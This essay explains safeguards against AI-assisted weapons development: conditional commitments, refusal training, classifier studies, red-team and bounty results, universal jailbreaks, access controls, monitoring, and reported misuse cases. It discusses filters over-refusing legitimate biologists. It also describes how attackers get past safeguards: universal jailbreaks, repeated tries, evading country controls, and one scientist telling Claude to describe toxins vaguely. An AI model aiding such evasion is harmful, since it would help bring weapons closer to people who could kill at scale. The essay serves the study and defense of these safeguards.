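# Why safeguards against AI-assisted weapons development may fall short, and what this means for AI companies' safety commitments

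## The feared misuse and the commitments made against it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain chemistry and biology to anyone who asks. Nearly all of that help is harmless, and much of it is useful to medicine. But a small part could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon able to kill large numbers of people, so the companies that develop the most capable models try to withhold it. They train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or answers and block or flag the dangerous ones. They also limit who can use a model, monitor what users do with it, and guard the computers that hold it. Measures like these, which a developer applies to its own model or service, are called safeguards. Mitigation is a broader term for anything that lowers the risk, including actions by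 governments, laboratories and suppliers.

Since 2023 some developers have also promised what they will do if the safeguards are not ready. These promises, called conditional or if-then commitments, take the form "if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place", with a delay if the mitigations need more time. X is called a capability threshold, though some authors call it a tripwire.

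### Who might misuse a model

Holden Karnofsky described the threat in a 2024 primer on such commitments for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He argues that a person with the right training could make a number of chemical and biological weapons on a modest budget and without especially hard-to-get materials, though he notes that experts dispute this for biological weapons. The danger is limited because few people have the training, and hardly any of them want to use it this way. He cites congressional testimony estimating that about 30,000 people could make pathogens of one particular family, and adds that others might give a lower number.

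As a rough calculation, thirty thousand people in a world of eight billion is about one in 270,000. If people who want to commit mass murder are as likely as anyone else to have the skill, then about one in 270,000 of them could act on the wish. If all of them had a model that advised as well as a human expert, answering questions for months and looking at photographs of work that had gone wrong, lack of skill would no longer stop anyone with some money and enough patience. This is the extreme case, and many of them would still fail, but it explains why Karnofsky worries so much about old weapons becoming available to people who couldn't make them before.

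Researchers use the word uplift for how much a model raises a person's chance of success compared with other available help, such as the internet. How much uplift a beginner gets is uncertain. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial to find out why models had failed to help novices. According to Homeland Security Newswire, they found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. This offers limited reassurance, because a better chatbot can correct that advice. It might have made little difference if the novices had failed only because they lacked tacit knowledge, the feel for the work that comes with practice.

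Trained scientists already have the skill, so a model only has to save them time or stand in for a colleague from a neighbouring field. This worry is no longer hypothetical. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the biological cases in it did not involve the company's strongest class of models. The phrase "could support" is cautious, and probably has to be, because a scientist working on a vaccine may ask much the same questions as one working on a weapon, so a request alone is weak evidence of intent.

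Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, sets a separate threshold for governments, which a model would cross if it could raise several moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts as of 2023. Recruiting such experts into a secret project is difficult and risky, and a model might make it unnecessary. A state can also devote substantial resources to attacking the safeguards, so protection that stops a lone amateur may be too weak. Karnofsky says that it might have to withstand concerted, state-backed attempts to get around a model's refusals or steal the model.

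Anthropic sets separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the tests behind their release, says a model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, if it can functionally replace the rare expert talent that is the limiting factor in making them.

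### Why knowledge matters more here than for nuclear weapons

The letters CB stand for chemical and biological. The company used to write CBRN, which adds radiological and nuclear weapons. In its Risk Report of February 2026 Anthropic gives its reason for narrowing the analysis for the time being: knowledge can speed up the development of chemical and biological weapons much more, while access to materials is the tighter limit on the other two. Someone with a perfect explanation of how a nuclear weapon works still lacks what goes into it, and a chatbot cannot supply that. (The company says that it continues to work with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks.)

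Of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic is more concerned about biological ones, especially pathogens with pandemic potential. A chemical attacker would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic total, which would give the authorities chances to notice. A biological attack may come without early warning, and defences against it are hard to build. To indicate the possible scale, the report cites estimates that COVID-19 cost the world trillions of dollars.

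If knowledge is what people lack to build these weapons, one response is to restrict the other things they need. Karnofsky grants in the Carnegie Endowment primer that tight enough restrictions on key supplies and technologies could put these weapons out of reach even for someone with expert advice. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND's researchers warn that no single measure will be enough and list several layers of defense: restrictions on access, screening of precursors, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. AI companies don't control most of these layers, and how much their own safeguards have to stop depends on how well the others work. Karnofsky advises preparing for the world as it is, with the gaps those layers have now.

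### Karnofsky's example of a commitment

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such commitments in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Despite these ties, his example is the clearest place to start, because he wrote it without the commercial and legal aims that can shape a company's own policy.

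The Carnegie Endowment primer sets the threshold at the ability to advise a malicious actor interactively, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. According to the footnotes, this actor probably has a college education but no deep expertise in the field, and can spend perhaps $50,000 and six months. A substantial chance means, for instance, more than 10%. The primer does not define "catastrophically damaging", but a later paper by the same author gives some idea of the scale. It looks for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion.

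Once a model has this capability, two requirements apply:

- The developer may deploy it only in ways and settings in which a determined actor would reliably fail to get such advice out of it.
- The developer may store it only where a terrorist or terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the model weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run and alter it.

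A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can.

The ban on storing matters even if a company never releases its model, because the weights are files that someone can steal. But tests can establish that a model has the dangerous capability only once the model exists, and by then the developer is already storing it. Karnofsky therefore expects that developers would have to pause further development at the first warning signs. He also suggests a buffer between the test result that triggers action and the dangerous capability itself.

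Karnofsky had two reasons to think that developers might struggle to meet these requirements. One is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant to withhold. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, which works for most questions in a field, so an attacker needs to find only one. Developers could easily train a model to refuse everything about biology, but that would make it useless to biologists. Getting it to refuse harmful requests reliably and answer the rest was an open problem in 2024, and Karnofsky saw no guarantee that anyone would solve it by a given date. He also considered keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the model altogether. A developer would have to find all the relevant training data beforehand, removing it might weaken the model at ordinary chemistry and biology, and missing any of it could mean repeating a very expensive training run.

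The other reason, which would hold even if nobody found another jailbreak, is that anyone who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and can run it without the developer's classifiers and monitoring. A developer can lose control this way through theft, or by releasing an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Karnofsky sees a case for promising never to publish a model that has crossed the threshold, but he leaves the question open, because published models bring large benefits to research and some risks may justify tighter safeguards without justifying the loss of those benefits.

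All this was preparation for a threshold capability that he judged in 2024 even the best models probably lacked. He pointed to a RAND study from that January, which had found no meaningful increase in the risk of a biological attack. The timing was part of the appeal, because people who expected the capability within a year and people who never expected it could accept the same promise. The second group would expect it to require little beyond some testing.

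In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the company that the model's November successor had not reached CB-2 either. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI gave a rating of High for biological and chemical risk, one level below Critical, to the biology model it released to approved organisations in October.

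Companies had by then been making conditional commitments for about three years. Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind had a Frontier Safety Framework by mid-2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, the early versions differed in how much they decided in advance. OpenAI's allowed deployment only if the risk after mitigation was "medium" or lower. Anthropic promised to pause whenever its ability to build larger models exceeded its ability to make them safe. Google DeepMind named the dangerous capabilities but left mitigations to be chosen case by case. Karnofsky welcomed all three as prototypes but did not expect voluntary promises to hold for long against large commercial opportunities. He wanted regulation to take over eventually, and in the meantime accepted that a company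 might reserve the right to stop complying if a less careful rival was close to overtaking it.

### What would count as sufficient

Each of these promises depends on some idea of when mitigations are good enough. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and to develop and deploy their systems further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Under this general standard, mitigations are sufficient when the residual risk, meaning the risk left after all mitigations are in place, is below a level that someone has chosen.

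Some invented numbers help separate the two parts of that definition. Suppose ten people a year try to get a model's help with a weapon, one in twenty gets past the safeguards, and the help raises such a person's chance of success by ten percentage points. The model then adds 10 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.05 successful attacks a year, or one every twenty years. If each attack does $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $5 billion a year.

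Every number in that calculation is an estimate that could be wrong. A red team, people paid to try to defeat the safeguards, can provide some evidence for the one-in-twenty figure. The number of attempts is harder to estimate because chemical and biological attacks by terrorists have been rare, and Anthropic acknowledges that current methods for estimating how much AI adds to their likelihood are very uncertain. A developer that wants to show its mitigations are sufficient has to assemble such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is below a stated level. That argument provides very little assurance if two or three of the estimates are each wrong by a factor of ten.

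Even if everyone agreed to expect one attack in twenty years, they would still have to decide whether to accept that risk. Karnofsky proposes that, in principle, mitigations should reduce the expected damage by more than they cost, including the benefits people lose when a developer delays or restricts a model. On the invented numbers, a safeguard that removed the whole risk would be worth up to $5 billion a year. Someone who thinks a company has no right to impose even a small chance of an epidemic on people without their consent will want a much lower level of risk, and further measurement will not settle that disagreement. Karnofsky concedes that judgements about risk tolerance will inevitably play a large role, and wants the general public to have a say in them.

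In practice, developers have often stated the result in words. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", though it also held that even a relatively modest increase in the risk of such an attack should be a high priority. Developers also choose the baseline against which they measure risk. In the same report, Anthropic distinguishes between marginal risk, which is what a company's models add to the risk from other developers' systems, and absolute risk, which is the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. A company whose competitors offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards can truthfully call its marginal risk small, no matter how likely an attack has become.

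## Refusal training and filters that block dangerous answers

In the invented calculation above, one attacker in twenty got past the safeguards. Following one request through the system is the easiest way to see what such a figure depends on.

In refusal training, a developer takes a model that has already learned from a very large body of text and trains it further on example conversations, so that it declines dangerous requests and answers the rest. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic that adds two classifiers to a model trained this way. The input classifier scores how likely each request is to be dangerous, and the system blocks any request that scores above a chosen cutoff. The rest go to the model, which may still refuse because of its training. If the model answers, the output classifier estimates after each token (a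 word or part of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a second cutoff.

An output classifier may intervene only after the user has read something useful. Sharma and colleagues examined 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts to see what text would already have been on the screen when the classifier intervened. Another model, acting as judge, rated the visible text as harmful in 1.17% of attempts.

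### Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a question. The chemistry and biology it learned earlier are still there, and an attacker only has to find a way of asking that the training didn't cover. Developers can train the model on each attack that succeeds, but when Sharma and colleagues tried this in early experiments, the lesson did not reliably carry over from one setting to another. (Some researchers try to take the knowledge out of the model instead, which has difficulties of its own.)

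The same study indicates how weak refusal training is on its own. In an automated set of jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, 86% succeeded against a version of Claude that had only refusal training. With both classifiers added, fewer than 5% did. The researchers had first removed every prompt that failed even on a model without refusal training, so the 86% is the success rate among prompts already known to work on such a model.

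They also replayed a sample of prompts that human attackers had written. A model with no safeguards gave a harmful answer to about 16% of these, and refusal training lowered that only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% seems low for a model that refuses nothing, probably because the attackers had changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers were often no longer what they wanted.

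### Honest users ask the same questions

Even if classifiers work much better, a developer who makes them stricter will also block more legitimate work, because a classifier uses only the conversation, and a vaccine researcher's question can look just like an attacker's.

Making a filter catch a few more dangerous requests can mean blocking thousands more harmless ones. Suppose a company receives a million requests a day, ten of them from people who want a weapon. Its filter catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand, or about a thousand a day. If the company lowers the cutoff until the filter catches the tenth, and the filter now blocks one harmless request in a hundred, it blocks another nine thousand harmless requests to stop one more dangerous one. That might still be worth it if the tenth person could start an epidemic. But most of the people wrongly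 blocked work in biology and chemistry, including those who develop vaccines and treatments. A company can exempt customers it has checked, though this means finding out who they are.

A better classifier improves the terms of this trade, which is where most of the research effort has gone.

### The Constitutional Classifiers study

The "constitution" in the name is a list of rules in ordinary language for which content the system should block and which it should allow. A model without refusal training uses these rules to write many example questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers then vary the examples, for instance by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the result. The list of allowed topics matters as much as the list of blocked ones, because without it the classifiers block too much. If a new kind of attack appears,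 the developer can change the rules and generate new examples.

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and an answer counted if it contained at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), but warn that this may be too high because it relies partly on participants' own reports.

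None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six at the half-detail standard. When answers had to be as detailed as an unrestricted model's, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

This result is strong, but the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Refusing that many requests also makes it much easier to resist attacks. The researchers therefore built a second version with better training data and different cutoffs. When applied only to chemical weapons, it raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. Under the broader rules used in the first test, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. But the study tested this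 version only with automated attacks and with prompts that people had written against the prototype.

The 0.38 figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 of them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the study, describes the increase as not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. An average over all users, most of whom never ask about chemistry, is a poor guide to how often the filter blocks a chemist.

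Sharma and colleagues list further limits. Participants got paid once they reached half the detail, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger. The automated grading sometimes failed to distinguish general knowledge from information someone could act on. All testing took place in a chat window with questions fixed in advance. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a programming error, which had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged an answer. The error was unrelated to the classifier's quality, but an attacker could still have exploited it.

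Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the prize required a single jailbreak that worked on every question, since one that worked on only some of them would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose this goal because they think a beginner, who cannot check the answers, needs reliable and detailed ones to the great majority of questions, and any wrong answer could ruin the attempt. Whether this is convincing depends on how the chances of error on each question combine.

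### Many steps and many tries

Suppose a project has ten steps, each needs one answer from the model, and the attacker gets a usable answer half the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.5^10, or about one in 1,000. A filter that fails half the time therefore looks much more effective against the whole project than it does on a single question, where it looks useless.

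Sharma and colleagues make a similar calculation with numbers from their test. They assume that a person completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on their best participant's results, they assume an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest, for an average success rate of 77% per step. The chance of completing fifty steps then falls from about 8% with an unrestricted model to about two in a million. They describe this as a reduction of roughly five orders of magnitude and stress that the calculation is only illustrative.

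One weakness, which they acknowledge, is that people can recover from a bad answer by asking again. If each try has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of fifty independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92.3%. An attacker who makes fifty tries at each of the ten steps gets through all ten about 45% of the time (0.923¹⁰). Those five hundred tries undo nearly all the protection that the number of steps seemed to give.

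Real tries aren't independent, so the calculation may overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chance of success. A filter that has blocked one version of a question will probably block most similar versions, so the fiftieth try may be much less likely to succeed than the first. But people also learn from what fails, which can make later tries more likely to succeed. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can recognise a usable answer, which a beginner often can't. And it assumes that nobody notices five hundred suspicious requests from one account, which depends on monitoring rather than on the filter.

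A universal jailbreak removes the protection in another way, because the same attack works at every step. If someone has an even chance of finding one, their chance of getting all ten answers is one in two rather than one in 1,000. Adding more steps hardly helps, since the jailbreak works on those too. The person who finds it can also share it with beginners who aren't skilled at attacking models.

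This supports the decision to concentrate on universal jailbreaks, at least for beginners. Willison's objection is stronger for people with training. A scientist who can already do nine of the ten steps needs help with only one, and a partial jailbreak may provide it. When Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said they were meant to prevent help with long weapons projects from beginning to end. It said they were not meant to stop jailbreaks that work only for some questions, or to withhold single facts that are commonly available.

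### Later versions of the classifiers

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try for a week to get a system protected by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used what Anthropic considered a borderline universal jailbreak.

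Anthropic points out that the test was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas an attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weakness. Both points are fair, but the second helps only if Anthropic notices the attack before the attacker gets the answers.

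*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Anthropic built next. The researchers first attacked the older design further and found four jailbreaks that got at least half the detail on all eight of their test questions, after an average of 27 hours' work each. The jailbreaks worked partly because the old output classifier evaluated answers without the questions, and an answer can look innocuous on its own. The new design uses an exchange classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together.

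This is more robust but takes 50% more compute to run, so the researchers looked for ways to use it less often. The production version begins with a probe, a very simple classifier that adds almost no compute because it works on numbers the main model already computes while writing its answer. The probe flags about 5.5% of traffic for a full classifier to check, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block. Because a false alarm from the probe leads only to this second check, the probe can be set to flag traffic on weaker evidence.

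The researchers counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the normal detail.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attack requests sent | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
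| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The new classifiers clearly cost much less to run. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that the first version made the models more expensive to use, and a company is less tempted to switch off a safeguard that costs almost nothing. The refusal rate is 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, but the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific questions than a conventional classifier did, so scientists may again face a disproportionate share of refusals.

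The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the older design's rate, attackers would have found three or four serious weaknesses in 198,000 requests, and they found one. That is encouraging, but it could be partly luck, and we can infer almost nothing from the difference between one weakness and two. The researchers also changed the questions and the prize money between some of the tests. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found a jailbreak that got the production version to answer all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the two-stage version either, but a footnote reports that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

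Even a successful jailbreak may be of limited use to an attacker, because getting a request past the filter this way can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered a set of hard science questions. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. This could be a serious obstacle for a beginner who can't spot a wrong answer. But the gap between the two results suggests that some jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less than others, and the researchers expect that attackers could find better ones.

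### What outside testers found

Most of these figures come from the company that built the safeguards. By October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had attacked the safeguards of several developers and found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so a skilled attacker can largely avoid the loss of ability that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

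The report found that getting past safeguards on biological misuse took much more effort for the later of two leading models released six months apart. Breaking the first model's safeguards took an expert 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second's took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a beginner would need far longer, which is surely right when the attack requires a new jailbreak, but inexperience is much less of an obstacle when a jailbreak is already public.

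*State of Jailbreaks* (Xander Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of the institute's red team, shows that protection was uneven. On one model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, while one for other harmful topics took about 10 minutes. Across different companies' latest models, the time ranged from around 30 minutes to five hours. A report that a new model resisted thousands of hours of attack and a social media post showing it writing something vile within a day may therefore both be true, because they may concern different topics.

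The thousands of hours and the seven hours are also compatible. Anthropic's totals combine the work of many people, most of whom can't have spent very long on it. The 4,720 hours of the first test come to about 26 for each active participant, and the 3,700 hours of the public test to about 11. The institute's figures are for specialists who do this for a living. Neither set of figures is much help in judging what a determined group could do in several months, and estimating risk from hours of effort requires further assumptions about who would make that effort.

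Results from 2026 are similar, though fewer concern biology. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT. It also reports that the team got instructions for a lethal mixture from another system, which the reporters agreed not to name.

Some developers' safeguards are far behind. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests well-known models with a standard collection of jailbreaks for weapons and cyberattacks. In July 2026, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the worst results. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. When an expert directed the search instead of relying on random trials, the testers found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini. An attacker can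 choose the least protected model that is good enough for his purpose, so one company's careful work on its filter protects the public only to the extent that other companies do something similar.

### What a strong filter demands of a company

The UK AI Security Institute has found little sign that models resist attacks better as they become more intelligent, although it was once reasonable to hope they would, because a more intelligent model would be better at detecting what an attacker was trying to do. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a test of scientific reasoning accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. More capable models can even be easier to attack if the defences around them stay the same. The institute attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort and money companies put into defences and which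 models they choose to protect.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy, describes what that effort involves. Researchers can build a good classifier on their own, but other teams have to fit it into the systems that serve customers while keeping those systems fast and cheap. The systems have to change again each time the researchers improve the classifier. Staff have to answer complaints from customers whose legitimate work it blocks and decide who gets an exemption. Anthropic also has to make sure that the same filters run on other companies' platforms that offer its models, or an attacker could use a platform without them.

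Much of the work on these safeguards depends on people who are busy with other things and have their own opinions about what is dangerous. If a few of them give it low priority, the safeguard may be weak even if the classifier is excellent. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached its present level of protection without something much like its written policy, which gave all these people a common goal and gave one senior person a reason to keep asking about it. He helped shape that policy, so he is not neutral, but he also says he is rather unsure whether protection against this particular misuse was worth the effort.

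## Limits on who can use a model and monitoring of what they do

When a filter can't distinguish a scientist from an attacker by their questions, the developer sometimes can, by checking who they are before giving them access or by reviewing how they used the model afterwards.

### Checking who the user is

The simplest check ties an account to a real person in a country the company serves. This mainly stops people who act on impulse or fear being traced. It also makes a ban more effective, because a banned user needs a new identity to come back. But most people planning their first attack would pass, since an identity check can't detect their plans.

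The check also covers only the person who opened the account, and someone else may be using it. Anthropic's September threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes an account that turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, hackers spent about three weeks using a stolen API key, the code that identifies a paying customer's software to an AI company.

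Anthropic can exempt customers who have good reasons to work on subjects that the filters block. Its staff vet these customers by hand and, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), consider whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with the company's policies and how well it protects its information. This vetting should keep out nearly every lone amateur, along with some honest researchers who have no suitable organisation behind them.

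According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the filters, and a few hundred other people had one. Anthropic was also willing to serve its models without the filters to as many authorised users of the US government's Secret and Top Secret networks as it had capacity for. Millions of people hold the necessary clearances, though getting and keeping one involves substantial vetting.

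Until November 2025, a large organisation could get an exemption for everyone who worked there. Since then, Anthropic has granted exemptions to individual employees who can show they need one. It has also begun to ask whether an organisation's own activities could substantially increase the risk of harm.

These changes reduce the number of people who could misuse an exemption, but some risk remains. Suppose one scientist in 100,000 would use an unfiltered model to make a weapon. A group of 10,000 then has roughly a one-in-ten chance of including such a person. That person would already have the training, and perhaps the laboratory, that a beginner lacks. Anthropic thinks it unlikely, "though not implausible", that an attacker will exploit an exemption, either as an approved customer or by stealing an approved customer's key. It expects to grant more exemptions over time.

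In 2026 Anthropic went further by offering one model with two levels of safeguards. The public version, Fable, has safeguards that restrict a wide range of biological research questions, including many with peaceful uses. The other version, Mythos, is not available to the general public. Anthropic says other developers have taken comparable steps with their most advanced biology capabilities.

Offering a separate version of a model to approved organisations eases the trade-off between blocking attackers and blocking scientists. A company can make the public version's filter much stricter if the biologists it blocks can use the other version. The public filter then stops beginners and skilled people without an approved employer, including honest people such as students or scientists at small institutes that nobody has vetted. Someone who already works for an approved organisation may still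 get access even if they intend harm.

### Finding misuse afterwards

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how a team investigates misuse that has already happened. The team starts from automatic detection, tips from partners or public information. It then tries to work out who the user is and what they were doing, and bans the accounts involved.

Offline classifiers can do part of the detection. Because they evaluate conversations afterwards, they can be larger and slower than a filter that must check an answer as it is generated. Investigators can also review everything an account has done over several weeks, which matters when no single request reveals the user's purpose. In a Russian procurement operation that Anthropic uncovered, each request for a quote or a tender document looked mundane on its own.

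Monitoring is difficult mainly because almost everyone who asks about biology has honest reasons. Suppose a company examines ten million biology conversations, ten of which are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest, which is probably better than any real detector would do. It would flag about 10 malicious conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

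If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flag, checking them all takes almost 1,700 hours. A company with ten million such conversations a week would need about forty full-time reviewers. Even if they judge 99% of the harmless flagged conversations correctly, they will wrongly accuse about 100 honest users while finding at most ten dangerous ones.

Making the detector more sensitive hardly helps, because it already misses only one malicious conversation in a hundred. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless conversations, there would be about 1,000 flags, and one in 100 would be real. Waiting until an account has collected several flags would not work well, because false alarms don't fall on users at random. A virologist asks about viruses every day and will collect flags faster than other users.

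This may be part of the reason Anthropic now relies less on offline monitoring. In May 2025 it presented the method as a way to identify jailbreaks in use and measure how often people found new ones. By February 2026 it had "de-emphasized" the method because the results weren't actionable enough to make it a priority.

Monitoring also requires keeping the conversations. Some services retain no data, and some of the scientists in the September report used Claude through them. Anthropic now argues that safe access to advanced biology requires at least some data retention. Honest companies with trade secrets may be reluctant to accept this.

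### Why reaction time matters

A ban can't take back answers that someone has already read, so monitoring is most useful when misuse takes a long time. Anthropic expects that a beginner would need to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months. A ban after two days would leave such a person with most of the project still to do, but after two months they may no longer need the model. Anthropic is unsure, though, whether beginners have to keep coming back. Someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help, in which case even a ban the next morning would be too late.

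Companies can gain time by finding weaknesses before attackers do, for example through bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report jailbreaks. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a jailbreak, which it calculated as $520 an hour for a skilled person who needed about 50 hours. By February 2026 the maximum was $45,000, and the programme had averaged more than 100 active participants a month. Someone who finds a jailbreak may still sell it to criminals if they offer more, so Anthropic also pays specialists to watch black markets for jailbreaks and leaked keys.

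Anthropic said in 2025 that once it knew about a weakness, it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that fixing more fundamental flaws could take weeks to months. It expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly known and still working on at most one day in every five to ten, or about 36 to 73 days a year. That would give an attacker who is prepared to wait plenty of time to use one.

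In the first nine months after Anthropic introduced the stronger filters, it knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public. Its specialists hadn't found any in private forums either, though the company admits they may have failed to get into the right ones. But Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that bounty hunters and outside testers reported, and any attacker who had found the same weaknesses could have used them in the meantime.

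### The five cases of September 2026

According to Anthropic, no company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. All five cases in Anthropic's September report involve working scientists whose research on viruses or toxins could support medicine or weapons. The scientists had got around controls meant to keep people in certain countries from using Claude.

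The first case began in May 2026, when the filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network, and informed other AI developers and government authorities. The platform's operator regained access within days. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit material about it.

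In the second case, a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's better models blocked this kind of work, so the scientist used the company's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these provided mainly clerical help with analysis and study design. The filters limited the help considerably but did not stop the project.

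In the third case, Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. The classifiers let it pass because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. But knowing which gene's removal makes a virus less harmful could also help someone preserve or strengthen that gene's function.

The other two scientists were redesigning toxins by computer, and the filter hardly interfered with their work. Anthropic had built it to stop novices from making known weapons, but these were experts working on new compounds. One project's stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines. In the other, the scientist told Claude to describe the toxins and proteins vaguely in progress reports for a national research programme. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from countries it does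 not serve. It is unclear whether the company would have found grounds for a ban if the same people had worked at a university in London.

### What outsiders made of the cases

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. Volz reported in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate. According to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the Times that nobody openly announces a plan to kill everyone. The company chose caution because of what might happen if it guessed wrong.

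Some biologists think it was too suspicious. The Greek outlet Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* summarises the virologist Kristian Andersen's argument, made to the journal *Science*, that many, if not all, of the experiments were essentially basic biology. Researchers often study mutations that have already appeared in nature, which can show how a virus spreads or how to treat it.

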